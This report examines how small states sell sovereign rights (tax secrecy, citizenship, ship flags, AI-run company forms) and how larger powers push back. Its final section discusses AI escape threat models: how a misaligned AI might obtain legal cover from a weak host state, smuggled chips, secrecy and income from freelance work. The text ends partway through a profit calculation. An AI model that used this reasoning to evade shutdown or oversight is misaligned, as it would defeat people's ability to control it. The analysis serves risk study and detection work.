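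The review essay *Harmful tax competition* (2007) gives more weight to the United States' break with the other OECD members in 2001. That May the new Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, said the United States would not help dictate other countries' tax rates. The OECD then backed away from strong sanctions and concentrated on exchanging information. Both explanations are probably right, because the havens' arguments had helped their American allies lobby against the project. But those arguments might have achieved little if the United States had still wanted sanctions.

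### How the havens lost bank secrecy anyway

In March 2010 the US Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts. If a bank refuses, payers in the United States must withhold 30% of the interest and dividends they owe it.

Few banks could afford that, whatever their governments thought about sovereignty. Where local secrecy laws prevented banks from complying, the banks had a reason to want those laws changed. More than 100 governments made agreements with the United States that let their banks comply.

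Other countries wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In 2014 the OECD approved the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities send one another data on foreigners' accounts every year. The exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 countries and territories have joined, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and most of the havens that had resisted the earlier campaign. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion by individuals had fallen by about two-thirds in less than ten years.

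The havens kept their low tax rates, which had been the OECD's first target, but lost much of their secrecy. Avi-Yonah (2008) judged the original campaign a partial success in *The OECD Harmful Tax Competition Report*, and later events support him. Sharman explains well why the havens won in 2002, but their victory lasted only until a large state found a way to penalize their banks directly.

The new system also gave tax evaders a use for bought passports. Banks report an account to the country where the customer is resident for tax. A customer who shows a Vanuatu passport and claims to live there might have his data sent to Vanuatu, which has no income tax, instead of to the country where he really lives. The OECD classed Vanuatu as a potentially high risk to the reporting system, according to the European Commission's *Suspension of the visa exemption for nationals of Vanuatu* (2024). The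 economists Langenmayr and Zyska found that deposits in tax havens rose after countries started selling citizenship, which is indirect evidence that some evaders use this method.

### Vanuatu loses visa-free travel

Vanuatu opened its citizenship schemes on 25 May 2015, three days before its citizens gained visa-free entry to the EU. The European Commission began investigating in 2017 and over the next four years warned the government that it might require visas again. In May 2022 the EU suspended visa-free travel for everyone whose passport was issued after the sales began. Border officers couldn't tell a bought passport from any other, so the suspension also applied to islanders who had only renewed theirs.

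The EU extended the suspension to all Vanuatuans in February 2023. *Regulation (EU) 2025/11 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which took effect in February 2025, made the visa requirement permanent. Vanuatu was the first country the EU removed from its visa-free list, according to IMI Daily's *EU Parliament Votes to Permanently End Vanuatu’s Schengen Visa Waiver*. Someone who bought citizenship in early 2016 still got about six years of visa-free travel.

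The sales continued, though revenue from them fell from 10.2% of GDP in 2021 to 5.3% in 2022. But revenue had already been falling, and it recovered slightly to 5.5% in 2023. Vanuatu told the European Commission that it had received 1,072 applications in 2021, 875 in 2022 and 1,113 in 2023. These numbers may be wrong, since Vanuatu supplied three conflicting sets. If they are right, demand had recovered by 2023 without access to Europe.

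One reason may be that Vanuatu still accepted Russians, whom the Caribbean sellers had stopped accepting. Russians submitted 237 of its applications in 2023. Vanuatu had already lost its best market, so it had less reason to turn away customers who would embarrass it.

### The EU's new rule and the Caribbean

The EU justified Vanuatu's suspension by citing the security risks of its scheme, but it no longer needs to cite such risks. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2441 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), in force since 30 December 2025, lets the EU suspend visa-free travel solely because a country sells citizenship to people without "any genuine link" to it. A first suspension lasts 12 months. The Commission can extend it by 24 months, then by up to 24 more while the EU decides whether to make it permanent.

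The EU, like Britain in Nauru's case, leaves other countries free to choose their citizens and only withdraws a favour, visa-free entry. If it has a visa agreement with the country, it must suspend that too.

The Commission relied on this rule in June 2026, when it asked for an end to Caribbean citizenship sales by June 2028, even though the five selling states had just tightened their vetting. Antigua's government answered that it "will not be pressured into a unilateral phase-out". It also complained that the EU's offers of development support were neither quantified nor binding, according to IMI Daily's *End CBI by June 2028 or Risk Schengen Access* (2026).

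The five leaders met in Dominica in July and asked for other sources of finance to replace the income. Abbas, in *Caribbean CBI States Submit Joint Response to EU “Phase-Out” Demand*, observes that their statement disputes the terms of a transition but not the idea of one. By September Dominica's prime minister, Roosevelt Skerrit, was still trying to schedule a joint mission to Brussels, and he thanked the Commission for being respectful, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *OECS leaders seek high-level EU meeting to discuss CBI* (2026). St Lucia has since replied in writing, The Rio Times reports. St Kitts and Nevis has agreed to close its scheme, but 19 months later than the EU asked.

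This resistance is much weaker than the havens' in 2001. The Caribbean governments are bargaining over time and money, and no large state has taken their side. Patrick Peters, who runs a company in the trade, told IMI Daily that the deadline merely extends an old threat, since the EU could have cancelled visa-free access at once. He has an interest in reassuring customers, but a two-year deadline leaves room for a deal. The Commission plans to consider Antigua's reply in a report due this month.

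The United States moved faster. In December 2025 President Trump announced partial entry restrictions on Antigua and Dominica from 1 January, citing their citizenship sales, according to Jamaica Observer's *OECS defends CBI programmes in Eastern Caribbean* (2025). In June, a leaked State Department cable had named both countries as candidates for restrictions. A later settlement let people keep using their existing US visas.

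### Malta and the Court of Justice

The EU couldn't threaten to require visas for Maltese citizens, because Malta is a member. A Maltese passport was also worth far more than a Caribbean one, since it gave the buyer the right to live and work anywhere in the EU.

The European Parliament condemned Malta's sales of citizenship in January 2014. The Commission opened formal proceedings only in October 2020, according to the Government of Malta (2025), and took the case to the EU's Court of Justice in March 2023. Advocate General Collins, who advised the Court, recommended dismissing the case, but the judges ruled against Malta in April 2025.

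According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Union citizenship* (2025), each member state sets its own conditions for nationality but must respect EU law. Nationality rests on solidarity, good faith and mutual rights and duties, so a member state can't grant EU citizenship through a commercial transaction. Member states must also be able to trust one another's decisions, because each must admit the others' new citizens.

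The Investment Migration Council (2025), the industry's trade body, complained that the judgment left the law uncertain and politicised. Malta nevertheless ended the scheme on 24 July 2025 (WH Partners, *The Maltese Citizenship Amendment Act*, 2025). It kept a power to naturalise people on merit, and the Government of Malta maintained that the ruling had confirmed its right to grant citizenship. The judgment depends on duties that EU members owe one another, so it doesn't bind Vanuatu or Dominica.

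### Cutting off the banks

In the 1990s Nauru licensed about 400 banks, most of which had no staff or offices on the island. A Russian central bank official said in 1999 that $70 billion had left Russia through Nauruan banks the year before. The figure was probably inflated, but it was announced during a money-laundering scandal involving Russian funds at the Bank of New York.

A bank that wants to send dollars usually needs an account at a bank in the United States. In December 1999 several large Western banks, including the Bank of New York and Deutsche Bank, stopped handling dollar transfers involving Nauru, Palau and Vanuatu, though no court or treaty required them to. Nauru's bank licences remained valid under its own law but were much less useful.

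Governments followed more slowly. FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, put Nauru on its first blacklist in June 2000. In December 2001 it asked its members to take countermeasures, such as scrutinizing Nauruan transactions more closely. It lifted the countermeasures in 2004, after Nauru had abolished its shell banks, and took the country off the list in 2005.

FATF now has a blacklist for the worst cases and a grey list of countries under closer monitoring. The IMF economists Kida and Paetzold estimated in 2021 that even being put on the grey list cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

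RUSI wants FATF's inspectors to examine ship registries as well. Cameroon, which has become a leading flag for the shadow fleet while on FATF's grey list, might then clean up its register to get off the list. However, FATF's sanctions rules cover only United Nations measures, such as those against North Korea, not European sanctions on Russian oil, so RUSI also proposes that Britain and the EU publish a list of high-risk registries. Banks and insurers could use it to turn ships away.

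Nauru still depends on foreign banks. After its only bank, an Australian one, decided to leave, Australia promised in a December 2024 treaty to help replace it. In return, Nauru agreed to seek Australia's consent before letting other countries into its banking sector.

### Boarding stateless ships

The law doesn't clearly settle what a warship may do once it has confirmed that a ship is stateless. American courts have held that any country may apply its laws to a stateless ship. Other governments say a country also needs a connection to the ship, for example that the ship has entered its waters or broken a law that applies to it.

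Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden have boarded and detained shadow-fleet ships, according to RUSI. France boarded the tanker Boracay in September 2025 and prosecuted its captain, but the ship sailed again within about a week. Even a short detention delays a valuable cargo, and the owner can't ask a flag state for help.

The hardest case so far is the Bella 1, a tanker that American forces chased across the Atlantic from the Caribbean. During the pursuit it was renamed Marinera and registered in Russia. The United States seized it in January 2026 with British support, and both governments said that a ship couldn't acquire a new nationality while it was being chased. The Law of the Sea Convention bars a ship from changing flags during a voyage, except in the case of a "real transfer of ownership or change of registry". Russia could therefore argue that the new registration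 was valid, but accepting that argument would let any stateless ship avoid seizure by registering with a willing state before it was boarded.

### How long each measure took

The table covers the period from the first official warning or formal step to the first practical effect. For the tankers, that period starts with a resolution by the IMO's members calling for action against the shadow fleet.

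| Measure | First step | First effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD sanctions on havens | 1998 | None | Never |
| US reporting law for foreign banks | March 2010 | July 2014 | 4 years 4 months |
| EU visas for Vanuatu | 2017 | May 2022 | About 5 years |
| US entry limits on Antigua and Dominica | June 2025 | January 2026 | About 6 months |
| EU case against Malta | October 2020 | July 2025 | 4 years 9 months |
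| Dollar cut-off for Nauru | 1999 | December 1999 | Months |
| Detention of falsely flagged tankers | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 months |

Malta kept selling citizenship for more than eleven years after the European Parliament's resolution. The slowest measures needed many governments to agree or a court to rule, while a president or a few banks could act within months. A buyer with a short-term purpose may therefore get everything he paid for before anyone stops him.

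The cases mostly support the claim about tolerance, except that larger states and international bodies usually blocked the use of purchased rights in their own markets, while the seller often kept selling elsewhere. Small states resisted best when the measure against them required divided large states to agree.

### Why enforcement is selective

Large states often protect the same business at home. The United States demands data on Americans' foreign accounts but has never joined the Common Reporting Standard, so it sends much less information than it receives. The Trump administration opened applications for a "gold card", which offers American residence for $1 million, in the same month that Trump restricted entry from Antigua and Dominica. The two offers differ because the United States checks people who will live in its own territory, whereas Antigua's customers can use their passports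 elsewhere.

There is a similar conflict of interest in shipping. The rich countries that capped the price of Russian oil wanted to reduce Russia's income without cutting off the supply, so they let Western companies keep shipping and insuring the oil if it sold below the cap. When the EU later proposed banning those services, Greece and Malta resisted, and RUSI thinks their shipping interests were a likely reason. The EU has made the ban conditional on agreement with the G7, which RUSI considers unrealistic under the current American administration.

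A rival power can also protect a seller's former customers, as Russia does for the nearly 70 tankers that moved to its register. But these are only about 3% of the shadow fleet, and the moves slowed after January 2026. RUSI suggests that Russia doesn't want to be responsible for old, poorly insured ships that might cause a major oil spill, especially while it seeks influence at the IMO. Some experts think Russia took the tankers mainly to obstruct the American blockade of Venezuela. Russia has left most of the fleet to weaker registries, which other states can still pressure.

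## Companies run by AI: which governments offer them legal standing?

An AI system can't register a ship or lease an internet domain in its own name, because the law treats it as property, and a contract it agrees to binds the person or company using the AI. A company has legal personality, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. An AI that made a company's decisions could therefore use the company's money to rent computers, hire people or buy another company.

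Since 2022, several governments have offered or proposed company forms for businesses run by software. One is the Marshall Islands, a small country with little else to sell, but the others include Argentina and Delaware.

### What changes without a human owner or manager

A company's owners supply its capital and can replace its managers, who decide what the company does and normally owe it duties of care and loyalty. Some organisations already lack one or the other, but a company with neither a human owner nor a human manager would be new. A charitable foundation has no owners, but human trustees run it. Somebody owns a holding company, even though it may have no staff and a nominee director who only signs papers.

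Suppose a company with $50,000 in assets causes $2 million of damage. Limited liability normally means the victims can collect only the $50,000. If a human director committed fraud, the victims could also sue him, and prosecutors could charge him. If an AI made the decision and nobody told it to, there may be no one else to sue for the other $1.95 million.

A company with no human owner could keep reinvesting its profits indefinitely, because nobody could claim them or dismiss the AI running it. Officials looking for a company's beneficial owner usually have to uncover a hidden human, but in this case there would be no human to find.

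### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already allows companies run by AI. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like. A founder could form an LLC as its only member, adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a piece of software's decisions, and then resign. If the company survived without members, the software's decisions would legally be the company's own.

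The obvious obstacle is that, under a model law many US states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override. He has also suggested that two LLCs could own each other, so that neither would run out of members.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected this reading of the law in 2018. An operating agreement is by definition an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what remains of it once the last member has left. A judge might also refuse to believe that legislators meant to create companies that nobody owns. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) repeats a more cautious claim, which Nay helped to make in 2023, that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from running a company without a human in charge. That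 seems right, but the lack of a clear prohibition is weaker than permission, and no court appears to have ruled on such a company.

### LoPucki's argument about competition

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that governments couldn't tell which companies it controlled because they don't know who controls the companies they register. A ban in one country would achieve little, since a company can quickly move its registration to another, and governments that compete for registration fees would have a reason to accept it.

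LoPucki expected AI-run companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over human-run ones because the threat of prison doesn't deter a program as it does a human director.

One objection is that a criminal AI wouldn't need a company without humans. An ordinary shell company with a paid nominee would give it much the same cover, and experiments by Findley and colleagues suggest that many formation agents would sell one with few questions. That makes the special legal form less important, but a criminal AI could still hide behind a company.

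The argument about competition is also too general, because competition doesn't always weaken the rules. Many tax havens tightened their company laws after years of pressure from larger countries. LoPucki's account fits the United States better. Agents in Delaware and Wyoming were among the least careful in those experiments, and no foreign government has managed to force American states to change.

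### The Marshall Islands: a company managed by a smart contract

The Marshall Islands first let DAOs register in February 2022, under its non-profit law, according to Winston & Strawn's *A New Frontier for DAOs’ Legal Recognition* (2022). That November it gave them their own company form, which for-profit businesses can also use. Much of the wording follows a 2021 Wyoming law, just as earlier havens had copied American company law.

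The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* lets a DAO choose to be "algorithmically managed". A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that acts automatically when set conditions are met, then manages the DAO unless the founding documents provide otherwise. An AI system such as a chatbot could send instructions for the smart contract to carry out, though it isn't a smart contract itself. Members owe the company good faith and fair dealing, but by default no duties of loyalty or care. The registrar must approve within 30 days any application that meets the requirements.

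The law still requires human involvement. A DAO needs at least one member and dissolves if all of them resign, which rules out Bayern's memberless company. When it forms and every year afterwards, it must give the registrar the name, date of birth, address, passport number and cryptocurrency wallets of each beneficial owner, meaning any member with at least 25% of the ownership or votes. If nobody has that much, the DAO must name whoever actually controls it. The registrar can also order a DAO to dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person".

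The law doesn't define "control". Someone who owns 30% of a DAO and has given his passport number might have no practical way to stop the smart contract. The registrar could decide that nobody controls the company, but might not notice the problem because the annual report would look normal.

The Act names a private firm, MIDAO Directory Services, as the registered agent that every DAO must have. The firm also oversees the DAO registry, according to Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home*. A former chief secretary of the islands co-founded the firm. This creates the same conflict of interest as hiring a contractor to run a ship registry.

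### Próspera's route for AI agents

Próspera, the private zone in Honduras, invites AI agents to form companies through an online interface that software can use directly. Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents* promises "legal personality, not personhood". The agent gets no rights of its own and acts through a company it has formed. Company formation is the only service open to agents so far, but Próspera plans to add others.

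An AI that files the forms is doing the job of a clerk at a formation agent, who doesn't own the clients' companies. Próspera doesn't state whether an AI may form a company that no human owns, but it applies the same checks to an AI as to a human customer, including identity, sanctions and beneficial ownership. If "beneficial owner" has its usual meaning, someone has to name a human.

The offer also depends on a zone whose legal basis the Honduran Supreme Court has declared void, so a foreign bank might refuse the company an account whether a person or an AI runs it.

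### Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations"

Argentine President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to replace the 1972 company law. Officials present the bill's AI provisions, low company taxes and no regulation of AI itself as ways to attract technology firms, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Argentine law doesn't currently recognise a company without people behind it, El Cronista reports.

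The bill creates two forms. La Capital's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) quotes the definition of the first, an "automated company", as one that needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Shell companies have never needed employees either, so this is less radical than it sounds. The second form is an Argentine version of the DAO, whose decisions can depend on a software protocol.

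The DAO must have human administrators, whose names go in the public register. A human promoter signs the founding document and is personally liable for the DAO's obligations until it is registered. Where money-laundering rules apply, the DAO must also appoint a human compliance officer. Only members whose identity the DAO has checked may hold its tokens, and a software change that defeats those checks is a ground for dissolving the DAO.

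The company pays for any harm the software does out of its own assets. An administrator is personally liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of his powers, or breaking the law or the company's rules. The Next Web cites legal commentary that a director who configures or supervises an AI remains answerable for what it does. It is less clear whether an administrator is liable if he didn't understand what the software was doing. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) raises the related problem of how a court should attribute intent and responsibility, and find proof, when a business has no human operators.

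The bill gives legal personality to the company, as existing law does for other companies, though some coverage, including La Capital's, describes it as giving legal personality to AI. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the company regulator in Buenos Aires, said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media had overstated what the bill contained. He would go further than the bill and give AI itself legal personality in order to regulate it.

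The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The committee heard twelve more speakers on 11 August (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento*). The corporate lawyer Ricardo Nissen said the bill's only use was to free businesspeople from liability. The head of the financial intelligence unit answered that the bill kept the defences against money laundering intact. The technology entrepreneur Sebastián Heredia Querro warned that founders would keep leaving for places like Delaware unless Argentina changed its law.

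In late September the bill was still in committee. A rival proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, would also allow automated companies, but its title refers to human responsibility: *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*.

### Milei against Harari and Suleyman

In June, Milei argued publicly about the plan with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari objected that company law exists partly to make sure somebody answers for a company's decisions, and that removing the accountable human defeats that purpose. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, sided with Harari and wrote that an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop.

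Milei replied that a legal category would make these businesses easier to regulate. He argued that software agents will trade anyway, and that a regulator can do more about a registered company than about an unregistered program. He has also promised to protect AI from "the deadly hand of premature and poorly understood regulation", as quoted in The News International's *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal* (2026). That promise is compatible with his argument, but it makes it harder to believe that better regulation is his main aim.

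His argument is still reasonable. A registered company has an address for lawsuits, assets that a court can seize and a registration that officials can cancel. However, the AI businesses that most need regulating are the least likely to register. Under the Argentine bill, officials would also need a court order to inspect parts of the software that the company protects as a trade secret.

Harari's objection applies better to the way Milei has advertised the plan than to the bill, which keeps human administrators. Milei compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Because that company had human directors and a human governor in the region, the example is a good warning about letting a company govern territory, but it doesn't show that keeping humans in charge makes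 a company accountable.

### Delaware's trial

In July 2026 Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced a proposal for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Her co-author, John Nay, runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project with the state, so both have an interest in its success. Delaware gets around a quarter of its general revenue from taxes and fees on companies.

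An AI agent would manage the AIC's daily business. The AIC could own property, take on debts and go to court. It would have a single member, either a person or another legal entity, who would have to keep it adequately funded. Otherwise, the member would be liable for its debts only if they used it to commit fraud or deliberately break the law. In the example of the company with $50,000, the victims could ask a court to make the member pay if that amount was plainly too little for the risks the business was taking.

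The state would admit AICs only to a supervised trial that ends after 30 months. A committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice would choose the participants. Each AIC would have to log its activities, warn the people it deals with that it is a test, and stay out of banking. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if the United States doesn't offer AI-run companies a careful form of legal standing, the companies will move offshore. LoPucki feared this kind of competition between jurisdictions, but Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez treat it as a reason for Delaware to act first.

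| Offer | Status | Who or what can run the company | Humans it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | In force since 2022 | Members or a smart contract | An identified beneficial owner and at least one person in control |
| Próspera | Open, in a zone that Honduras's top court has declared void | Not stated; an AI agent can form it | Probably a beneficial owner |
| Argentina | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | A software protocol, under human administrators | Administrators, a promoter and sometimes a compliance officer |
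| Delaware | Proposal for a 30-month trial | An AI agent | A member, who may be another legal entity |

None of the four jurisdictions clearly allows a company with no human in any role. Delaware would go furthest in letting an AI manage a company. The member may itself be a company, so the committee would have to find out whether a person owns or controls it.

### AI managers with human owners

Some legal scholars would let AI systems run companies, provided that people own them. In one design, the AI runs an operating company that has a fixed purpose and belongs to a holding company controlled by humans. The humans can inspect the operating company's accounts, replace the AI or close the business. Supporters of this design are preparing a pilot with ordinary limited companies in the European Union. They think the design could work whether or not AI systems are conscious, because the legal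 personality belongs to the company.

This leaves someone who can stop the AI, though an owner who profits from it may not want to. It doesn't by itself compensate victims. The holding company has limited liability too, so the law would need something like Delaware's funding rule to make that company pay.

### Laws against AI personhood

Other legislators want to rule out legal standing for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", but concluded in 2020 that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

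A ban on legal personhood for AI does little about AI-run companies, because the company is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. Utah has such a ban and also a law that gives decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) legal standing, and the two don't conflict. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities", stopping them from owning property, and barring them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. But American courts usually leave a company's internal organisation to the state that chartered it, so an Ohio ban might not reach a Wyoming company that did business in Ohio.

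Ohio's bill also wouldn't clearly cover a company whose human director approves whatever an AI recommends. Such a director could satisfy Argentina's requirement for a human administrator, though he could be sued or prosecuted for what he signed. Nominee directors already take a similar risk for a fee.

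## Would legal cover bought from a weak state help a misaligned AI?

Some people who study AI worry that a misaligned system could escape its developer's control and keep running where nobody can switch it off. A government might make such a system harder to stop by selling it legal cover, meaning a recognised company, secure property and a promise of protection. There is no public record of an AI trying to buy this, so the arguments on both sides rely on imagined scenarios and on what happened when people bought similar rights.

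### Karnofsky's headquarters and Shulman's bargain

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a similar idea in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asked how a large population of AIs working together could keep people from shutting them down. Most of their servers would be in a few places that people could attack or unplug, so the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories. One way to defend it would be to make a deal with a government. Karnofsky thought that once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

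The researcher Carl Shulman described such a deal in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. An escaped AI could offer advanced technology to governments that had fallen behind in AI or were on bad terms with the rest of the world, such as North Korea's, in return for server farms and workers. It could hand over something useful first to show that the offer was real. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, wondered what government would be stupid enough to accept, although he could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that no cloud company would serve. Shulman replied that a government might accept for fear that another would if it refused.

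In Karnofsky's scenario the host government provides armed protection, and in Shulman's it provides buildings and labour. Neither argues that an AI would buy legal standing from a weak state. That argument is a reconstruction that combines their scenarios with evidence about states' legal powers from the trade in ship flags, passports and special zones.

### The case that it would help

An AI can hold some money without any government's permission, because a program can control a cryptocurrency wallet. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists such wallets among the tools an "unstoppable" agent might have. But the owner of a building or a power station usually wants a customer it can bill and sue, such as a registered company with a bank account.

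Access to courts may be worth more to an AI than a bank account. If an AI worked through a human front who stole from it, it couldn't sue without revealing itself. The businessman with the secret tanker had the same problem. A company that a government had knowingly allowed an AI to manage could sue the thief openly.

The host's consent would matter most when somebody abroad wanted to switch the AI off. Police in Virginia can enter a data centre with a court order and cut the power, but they have no authority on a Pacific island. The American government would have to ask the island's government to act and, if it refused, decide whether to threaten it, impose sanctions or use force. The host might also have signed a guarantee like Próspera's and worry about a claim for damages if it agreed to the shutdown.

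The host might not realise that it was sheltering anything dangerous. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, debates about AI in many middle powers and emerging economies centre on dependence on foreign firms and exploitation by them, rather than on rogue AI. A minister offered a data centre, some jobs and a yearly fee would probably think he was dealing with an ordinary foreign investor.

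A host state could be useful to a misaligned AI even if it eventually gave in to outside pressure. Such pressure has taken between a few months and about five years to have any effect on sellers of other sovereign rights. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the first kind, people can still contain the AI and neutralise the threat. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends investing immediately in measures that restrict what an AI can attack. Whoever won, a few months of legal argument might be enough to turn an incident of the first kind into one of the second.

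### The case that it would not

As Karnofsky himself points out, a misaligned AI could get most of these benefits more cheaply from people who didn't know what they were working for. Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. The authorities would find the AI's headquarters hard to detect because it would officially belong to people, and it might look like a small trading firm. Many agents in rich countries were willing to sell anonymous companies, which can sign a lease or sue a supplier as well as a Marshall Islands company can.

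Research on self-replicating AI also suggests that an AI wouldn't need a host state. In 2024, METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote about AIs that might copy themselves between computers without human help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on that work, lists what they would have to do: earn money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies, and adapt to security measures. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, later used a similar breakdown for its RepliBench tests, and neither list includes getting a government's permission.

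The 2025 survey reported that an AI would need to complete software tasks that take a person weeks. GPT-5, then a new model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, starting from GPT-5's level, AI would reach tasks of two working weeks, or 80 hours, around August 2028. The survey reports signs that progress is speeding up, so AI could reach that level sooner.

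Recognition would also make the AI easier to find. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that large server farms are easy to identify and that an AI takeover would be most vulnerable in its earliest phase, so he expected an AI to begin in secret if it could. An AI whose copies are spread around the world is much harder to remove. For that case, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. Cutting the power to one known building on an island would be far less drastic than these options.

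Even legal protection much stronger than a company's might not prevent an AI from being shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that states would still have to protect people from AI systems that the law treats as persons. Temporarily pausing the server that runs such a system wouldn't amount to killing it. The paper adds that a state may sometimes break international law by failing to protect civilians from killers who don't work for any government, and that these would probably include AIs. A government that sheltered a dangerous AI could therefore be breaking international law.

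An AI that could defend its host against a major power wouldn't need the host's law. In one of Shulman's scenarios, AIs threaten governments with a biological weapon, and the AIs' legal status wouldn't matter to a government facing that threat. A weaker AI would have to rely on its host for defence, and a host like Nauru has no army. Legal cover would matter most to an AI that was too weak to fight but valuable enough for its host to resist foreign pressure. AI systems might stay in that range for anywhere from months to years.

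The two sides disagree about whether an AI gains more from secrecy than from recognition, where it could get computing power, how much it could earn, how much a delay is worth, and whether a rival power would protect the host.

### Secrecy and the location of computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, including rich ones such as Japan and Germany. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

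A small state will struggle to close the gap. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects companies and governments to put almost $1 trillion into data centres this year, about $670 billion of it from America's largest technology companies. A microstate would have to import the chips, and a large AI data centre can use more electricity than a small island's entire grid supplies.

But governments have failed to track every chip. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 alone, enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

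A single AI would need far fewer chips. Shulman gave the example of a very large model that takes up 80 terabytes, which would need about 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. That is 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China. Developers can also train smaller models that keep many of a larger model's abilities. A weak state could therefore plausibly host a few copies of an advanced AI, but probably not the hundreds of millions that Karnofsky imagined.

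A few copies might also escape notice. Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Intelligence agencies presumably know about much more of it, but a thousand chips would fit in an ordinary industrial building. The AI would lose this secrecy if its host state announced a special law for it.

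Better tracking could largely settle whether a weak state could supply a misaligned AI with advanced chips without a stronger state's knowledge. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses methods that would help regulators check where chips are. If regulators adopted such methods and could account for nearly all advanced chips, a weak state would struggle to supply them secretly. If thousands of missing chips turned up in poorly governed countries, that would suggest secret supply was feasible.

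When investigators find AI agents running without permission, they could record whether the agents were using hacked machines, servers rented by human fronts or openly registered companies. If almost none were using registered companies, that would suggest legal recognition wasn't worth the loss of secrecy. Researchers could also measure how long outsiders take to notice a new data centre of a given size in a country that doesn't publish permits.

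### What an AI could earn

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and web apps. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.

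The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, or $600 each on average. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project. Suppose a misaligned AI takes on projects at the average price, gets paid only when its work matches a professional's, and always spends the full $150. Its expected profit per attempt is:

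0.413 × $600 − $150 = about $98

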